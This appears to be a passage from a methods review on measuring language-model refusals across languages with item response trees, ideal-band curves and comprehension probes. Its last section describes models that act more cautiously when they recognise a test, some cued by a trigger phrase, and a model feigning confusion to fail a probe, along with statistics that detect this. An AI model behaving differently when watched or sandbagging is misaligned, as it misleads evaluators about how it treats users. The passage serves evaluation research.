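### The ideal-band model

For propensity alone, there is the ideal-band curve of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the product of a rising and a falling logistic curve:

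P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, and b_l and b_u are the limits of the ideal band for one question. The parameter *a* is replaced with *a* + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band. This makes the curve steeper when the band is narrow. A is then set so that the curve always peaks at 100%.

In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 bet is worth the most on average. A reckless model picks the $500 bet and an overcautious one takes the $10, so on a scale of risk aversion the band runs from −3 to 1. With *a* = 1, the chance of picking the best bet is 100% at θ = −1, 54% at either limit and 17% at θ = 2. Without the two adjustments, a model in the middle of the band would pick the best bet only 78% of the time.

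They tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. Each had about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that ability should hardly matter. Twelve models answered them under instructions to show the propensity at one of seven levels. For most combinations of model and propensity, the estimated propensity and the instructed level had a correlation of 0.9 or more. Nvidia's Nemotron was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.12 for introversion.

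This design isolates propensity by making ability irrelevant. A tester can't do the same with harmful requests in Igbo, because some models can understand almost none of them.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also combined the two kinds of trait. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would correctly handle each of 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying passage. Using ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, the classifier had an average AUC of 0.676. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average to 0.694, and adding ratings for the other three propensities as well gave 0.690. On six ordinary benchmarks, including law school and college entrance exams, propensity ratings raised the AUC by 0.019 when the classifier had not been trained on the benchmark, but produced no clear gain when it had.

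So including propensity slightly improves predictions based on ability. But the classifier only predicts whether a model will fail, not whether it fails from inability or unwillingness.

An overlapping team, Romero and colleagues, has since extended the method to 28 propensities, such as conscientiousness, need for power and Machiavellianism, but none of them is a tendency to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each designed to separate two neighbouring levels of one propensity. GPT-5.1 then rated the ideal band of each question without seeing the intended one. The two bands were identical for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. An error of one level matters because the question then separates a different pair of levels from the intended one. This check covers only the questions, not any model's propensities.

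### Three factors in safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did measure refusal, and they let the data determine how many traits there were. After estimating a separate trait for each of their eight benchmarks, they ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that explain why models' results on different tests rise and fall together. This part used the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%:

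| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a fairly strong one with contextual harm (0.65).

AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are both sets of harmful requests, yet surprisingly neither belongs to the refusal factor. A language model scored every benchmark in the refusal factor, while simple text matching scored both benchmarks in the contextual harm factor, so these factors may be separate partly because the scoring methods differed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also say that they can't cleanly decide between two and three factors, and that the factor names are only summaries.

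A factor analysis of refusals in several languages would probably find a factor shared by the Igbo prompts, but it couldn't show whether the cause was poor comprehension, weak safety training in Igbo or an unreliable judge. To measure comprehension, researchers have to include it in the statistical model from the start and collect data on it.

### Skipped exam questions

An *item response tree* treats each answer as the result of a series of yes-or-no steps, and each step has its own trait and its own difficulty. De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, use the example of an exam on which people skip some questions. Böckenholt published models of the same kind that year. The first step is whether the person answers at all, and the second is whether the answer is right:

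P(skipped) = 1 − σ(θ₁ − b₁)

P(wrong) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · (1 − σ(θ₂ − b₂))

P(right) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

θ₁ is the person's tendency to answer and θ₂ is their ability. If θ₁ − b₁ = 1 and θ₂ − b₂ = 0, the person skips the question 27% of the time and gets it right half of the time when they do answer.

Without such a tree, an examiner has to count skipped questions as wrong or leave them out. Counting them as wrong mixes ability with caution, and leaving them out assumes that skipping has nothing to do with ability. Safety testers make the same choice about deflections when they pick between the plain and adjusted refusal rates.

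People who skip more questions may also be less able, so several models estimate how ability and the tendency to skip vary together. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* describes one by Holman and Glas, and *Modeling Skipped and Not‐Reached Items Using IRTrees* adds questions the test-taker never reached. The problem also arises outside exams. Johansson, Savi and Hofman (2024), in *A Problem that Shouldn't be Skipped*, found that skipping makes single-trait estimates of ability less accurate on an online learning platform. Storme, Myszkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Personality Traits Leading Respondents to Refuse to Answer a Forced-Choice Personality Item*, used a tree model to study people who decline to answer.

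Researchers can check whether the steps involve different traits by comparing how well a one-trait tree and a two-trait tree fit the data. De Boeck and Partchev did this with 316 people's answers ("no", "perhaps" or "yes") to 24 questions about verbal aggression. The two-trait tree fitted clearly better. The trait behind saying anything other than "no" correlated at only 0.39 with the trait behind choosing "yes" over "perhaps".

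### A tree for refusals

For harmful requests, the first step would be whether the model understood the request, and the second whether it refused. But these trees require each kind of response to come from only one branch, and refusals come from two, because models sometimes refuse requests they haven't understood.

Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2025), in *Modeling Within- and Between-Person Differences in the Use of the Middle Category*, solved a similar problem in questionnaires. People choose "neutral" because they hold a neutral view, or because they can't or won't give an informative answer:

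P(neutral) = P(uninformative) + P(informative) · P(neutral | informative)

This formula has the same form as R = c·w + (1 − c)·g with *g* = 1, as if every misunderstood request led to a refusal. Fitting it to 2,000 people's answers to a test of Machiavellianism gave an estimate that 31% of the neutral answers were uninformative.

Failing to account for uninformative answers can substantially distort a model's estimates. In simulations where 20% of answers were uninformative, a single-trait model pulled estimates of people's traits towards the average and made the questions seem less discriminating than they were. With 50 questions, the two-step model reduced the average bias in the trait estimates by about 45%. Misread requests probably make harmful prompts seem less discriminating in the same way.

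Tijmstra and Bolsinova needed no extra data because the questionnaire had four answers besides the neutral one. Their model assumes that anyone who chose one of those four was answering informatively, and uses the pattern of those answers to estimate how many truly neutral ones to expect. Refusals provide much less information, because a non-refusal may also come from a misread request, and there are no neighbouring answers from which to predict the number of informed refusals.

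A comprehension probe supplies the missing data. It sorts the requests into understood and not understood, so each of the four possible results comes from a single branch:

| Probe and response | Understood? | Refused, if understood | Refused, if not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, refused | 1 | 1 | – |
| Passed, not refused | 1 | 0 | – |
| Failed, refused | 0 | – | 1 |
| Failed, not refused | 0 | – | 0 |

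The equations for the two main steps are

P(understood) = σ(u − d)

P(refused | understood) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here *u* is how well the model understands the language and *d* is how hard the request is to understand in it. θ is how strict the model is in that language, and *b* is how hard the request is to refuse once the model has understood it. The blind refusal rate *g* covers the last column and can have its own equation if there is enough data. The overall chance of a refusal is then

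P(refused) = σ(u − d) · σ(a(θ − b)) + (1 − σ(u − d)) · g

This is the same formula for the refusal rate again, except that *c* and *w* can now differ for every model and every request.

Existing software can fit such a tree. De Boeck and Partchev's method doesn't allow discriminations to vary, which is a serious restriction for safety prompts. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026) shows how to fit trees with mirt, a statistics package that can estimate discriminations.

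### What must stay the same across languages

To compare willingness in English and another language, L, a tester needs anchor prompts with the same *a* and *b* in both. Once the model has understood an anchor, that prompt must be equally hard to refuse in either language. If all the prompts became harder to refuse in L, the result would still look exactly like a drop in θ, as in a translated exam. The probe deals with the most likely cause of such a shift, poor reading. The remaining causes are narrower, such as a translation that makes every request sound more innocent.

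Comprehension doesn't need anchors for this purpose, because the refusal rate depends only on whether the model understood the request. If it didn't, it makes no difference whether the cause was a low *u* or a high *d*. The tester still needs to check the translations separately, since a garbled prompt also raises *d*.

The probe must also be equally strict in every language, and the judge equally accurate, unless the tester corrects for the differences.

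No study appears to have fitted such a tree to refusals in several languages. Nawal and colleagues came closest. They gave ten models both a comprehension probe and the harmful requests, but reported comprehension and refusal as separate rates. Their matched data could in principle support a tree with an extra step for whether the model fetches the web page.

### Splitting a 38-point gap

Suppose a tester gives one model 200 harmful prompts in English and in L, together with a perfect comprehension probe:

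| | English | L |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | 196 of 200 (98%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Refused, of those understood | 176 of 196 (89.8%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Refused, of those not understood | 0 of 4 (0%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| All refusals | 176 of 200 (88%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The refusal rate is 38 points lower in L than in English. One can find out how much of that difference comes from comprehension by replacing the English rates with the rates for L one at a time.

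If comprehension changes first, from 98% to 60%, the refusal rate falls to 0.60 × 89.8% = 53.9%. Comprehension then accounts for 34.1 points, and the changes in *w* and *g* account for the other 3.9. If *w* and *g* change first, the refusal rate falls to 0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 12.5% = 73.75%. The drop in comprehension then lowers it to 50%, which accounts for only 23.8 points.

The results differ because a misread request lowers the refusal rate only if the model would otherwise have refused it. In English, understanding a request raises the chance of refusal from 0 to 89.8%. In L, it raises the chance from 12.5% to 75%, or by 62.5 points. Comprehension fell by 38 points (coincidentally the same size as the gap), which lowers the refusal rate by 38 × 0.898 = 34.1 points using the English figures, or 38 × 0.625 = 23.8 points using those for L. The 10.4-point difference comes from the two changes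 acting together, and it can't be divided between them however much data is collected.

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each parameter's effect over every possible order of changing *c*, *w* and *g*. It assigns 28.9 points to comprehension and 11.7 to willingness, and subtracts 2.6 for the blind refusals, which narrow the gap. This average doesn't answer a practical question, but the two original figures do. Refusals in English would fall by 34.1 points if the model understood English as badly as L. Refusals in L would rise by 23.8 points if the model understood L as well as English and otherwise stayed the same. A developer who plans to improve the model's grasp of L needs the 23.8-point figure, and should also know that the number of requests the model understands and doesn't refuse would rise from 30 to 49.

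This forecast assumes that the model would refuse newly understood requests as often as the 120 it already understands. A tree can do better by using the English results to estimate how hard each request is to refuse. Suppose that in English the model refused 112 of those 120 requests, but only 64 of the other 76 it understood. Its odds of refusing the 120 fell from 112/8 = 14 in English to 90/30 = 3 in L. If the odds for the other 76 fell by the same factor, the model would refuse about 53% of them in L, not 75%. The forecast overall refusal rate would then be 65.5% instead of 73.75%.

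The most useful figures to report are the table's comprehension rate, refusal rate for understood requests and blind refusal rate, each with its counts. The tester should add the refusal rate for requests understood in both languages, to guard against selection bias. Anyone who splits the gap should give both 23.8 and 34.1. The tester should also report sampling error, which gives the 14.8-point difference in *w* a 95% margin of about ±9 points even if the probe is perfect.

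A tree expresses the same changes in logits. If all prompts were equally difficult, comprehension would fall by 3.5 logits and strictness by 1.1. These figures don't depend on the order in which the two changes are considered, but they don't add up to the 38-point gap.

### When the probe is wrong

Errors in the probe can change the split a good deal. In the next table, the probe is still perfect in English, and the model's behaviour is the same throughout. Only the probe's results in L change:

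| Probe in L | *c* | *w* | *g* | Points due to comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 75% | 12.5% | 23.8 to 34.1 |
| Passes 20 misunderstood requests | 70% | 66% | 12.5% | 15.0 to 25.1 |
| Fails 20 understood requests | 50% | 75% | 25% | 24.0 to 43.1 |

A lenient probe makes the model look less strict than it is, because it counts some misread requests as requests the model understood and didn't refuse. Bin Safi's results suggest this is a real danger, since a model may recover a meaning when asked but not use it when answering. A strict probe inflates the blind refusal rate, and its upper figure for comprehension is larger than the whole gap.

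The table assumes that the errors are unrelated to refusal. A model that declined to summarise some harmful requests would fail the probe on requests that it understood and would probably refuse. If all 20 wrong failures were of this kind, *w* would come out at 70% and *g* at 30%.

The tester can correct for the probe's errors the same way as for a judge's, by having people check a sample in each language.

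### Correlated traits and too few models

Models that read L well have probably also had more safety training in it, so *u* and θ are likely to correlate. A tree can estimate that correlation. With a probe, each trait has its own data, so the two can be estimated separately even if they are highly correlated. De Boeck and Partchev describe a study of intelligence tests in which a model with separate traits for fast and slow answers fitted better than one with a single trait, although the two traits correlated at close to 0.90.

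The correlation matters more for forecasts, since a developer might use it to predict whether a model will become stricter as it learns more L. Even if models that read L better also tend to be stricter in it, that pattern could come entirely from differences between companies, so it wouldn't show that teaching a particular model more L makes it stricter.

The small number of models is a bigger obstacle. The intelligence tests had 503 and 726 test-takers, and Tijmstra and Bolsinova simulated 1,000 or 2,000. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 to 82 models per benchmark, and used only the English version of the one multilingual benchmark.

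Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a standard fit was unstable even with their much larger set. They split the models into random halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items in the other half. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Priors that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

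A tree needs more data than these single-trait models. With 200 prompts in two languages, it must estimate 400 values of *d* and at least 200 of *b*, and only requests that a model understood help to estimate *b*. Nawal and colleagues' four small models recovered the goals of about 10% of the 296 Igbo requests, which leaves about 120 usable results across all four models. More prompts help to place a model on the scale. In Tijmstra and Bolsinova's simulations, longer tests made the estimates of people's traits more accurate, while doubling the number of people made no notable difference. But estimating the difficulty of each prompt takes more models. With only a handful of models, simple counts like those in the worked example are safer than a fitted tree.

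### Models that behave differently when tested

All of these estimates assume that a model responds to a test as it would to a user. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied what happens when this assumption fails by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which makes a model look safer than it is. Some models got this instruction for every prompt, some only for the type of harm they handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

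A person-fit statistic can catch this by measuring how improbable a model's answers are, given its estimated trait. A model that refuses the hard items but fails easy ones gets a poor score, as might a student who had seen some of the answers in advance. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught 90% of runs in which models were cautious about only one type of harm and 97% of runs with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of runs in which models were cautious throughout, because these models look much like ones that are just stricter. Comparing a model's estimate with its earlier one caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind.

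In a multilingual test, a model that is more cautious when it recognises a test could show a language gap for that reason alone. It might recognise a well-known English benchmark but not its Igbo translation, and so be stricter only in English. The tree's estimate of θ would correctly be lower in Igbo, but the gap would reflect how well the model recognises tests rather than how it treats users in the two languages.

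A model that feigned confusion could deliberately fail the probe too, and the tree would record its unwillingness as a lack of comprehension. A person-fit statistic for the probe might reveal this if the model failed easy requests and passed hard ones. If it feigned poor comprehension consistently, its results would look like those of a model that reads L badly. An earlier estimate of its comprehension might expose it, and so might a high score on an ordinary reading test in L, as long as the model didn't pretend there too. The models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' experiment were only following instructions, and the researchers warn that their checks might not catch a model trained to evade them.
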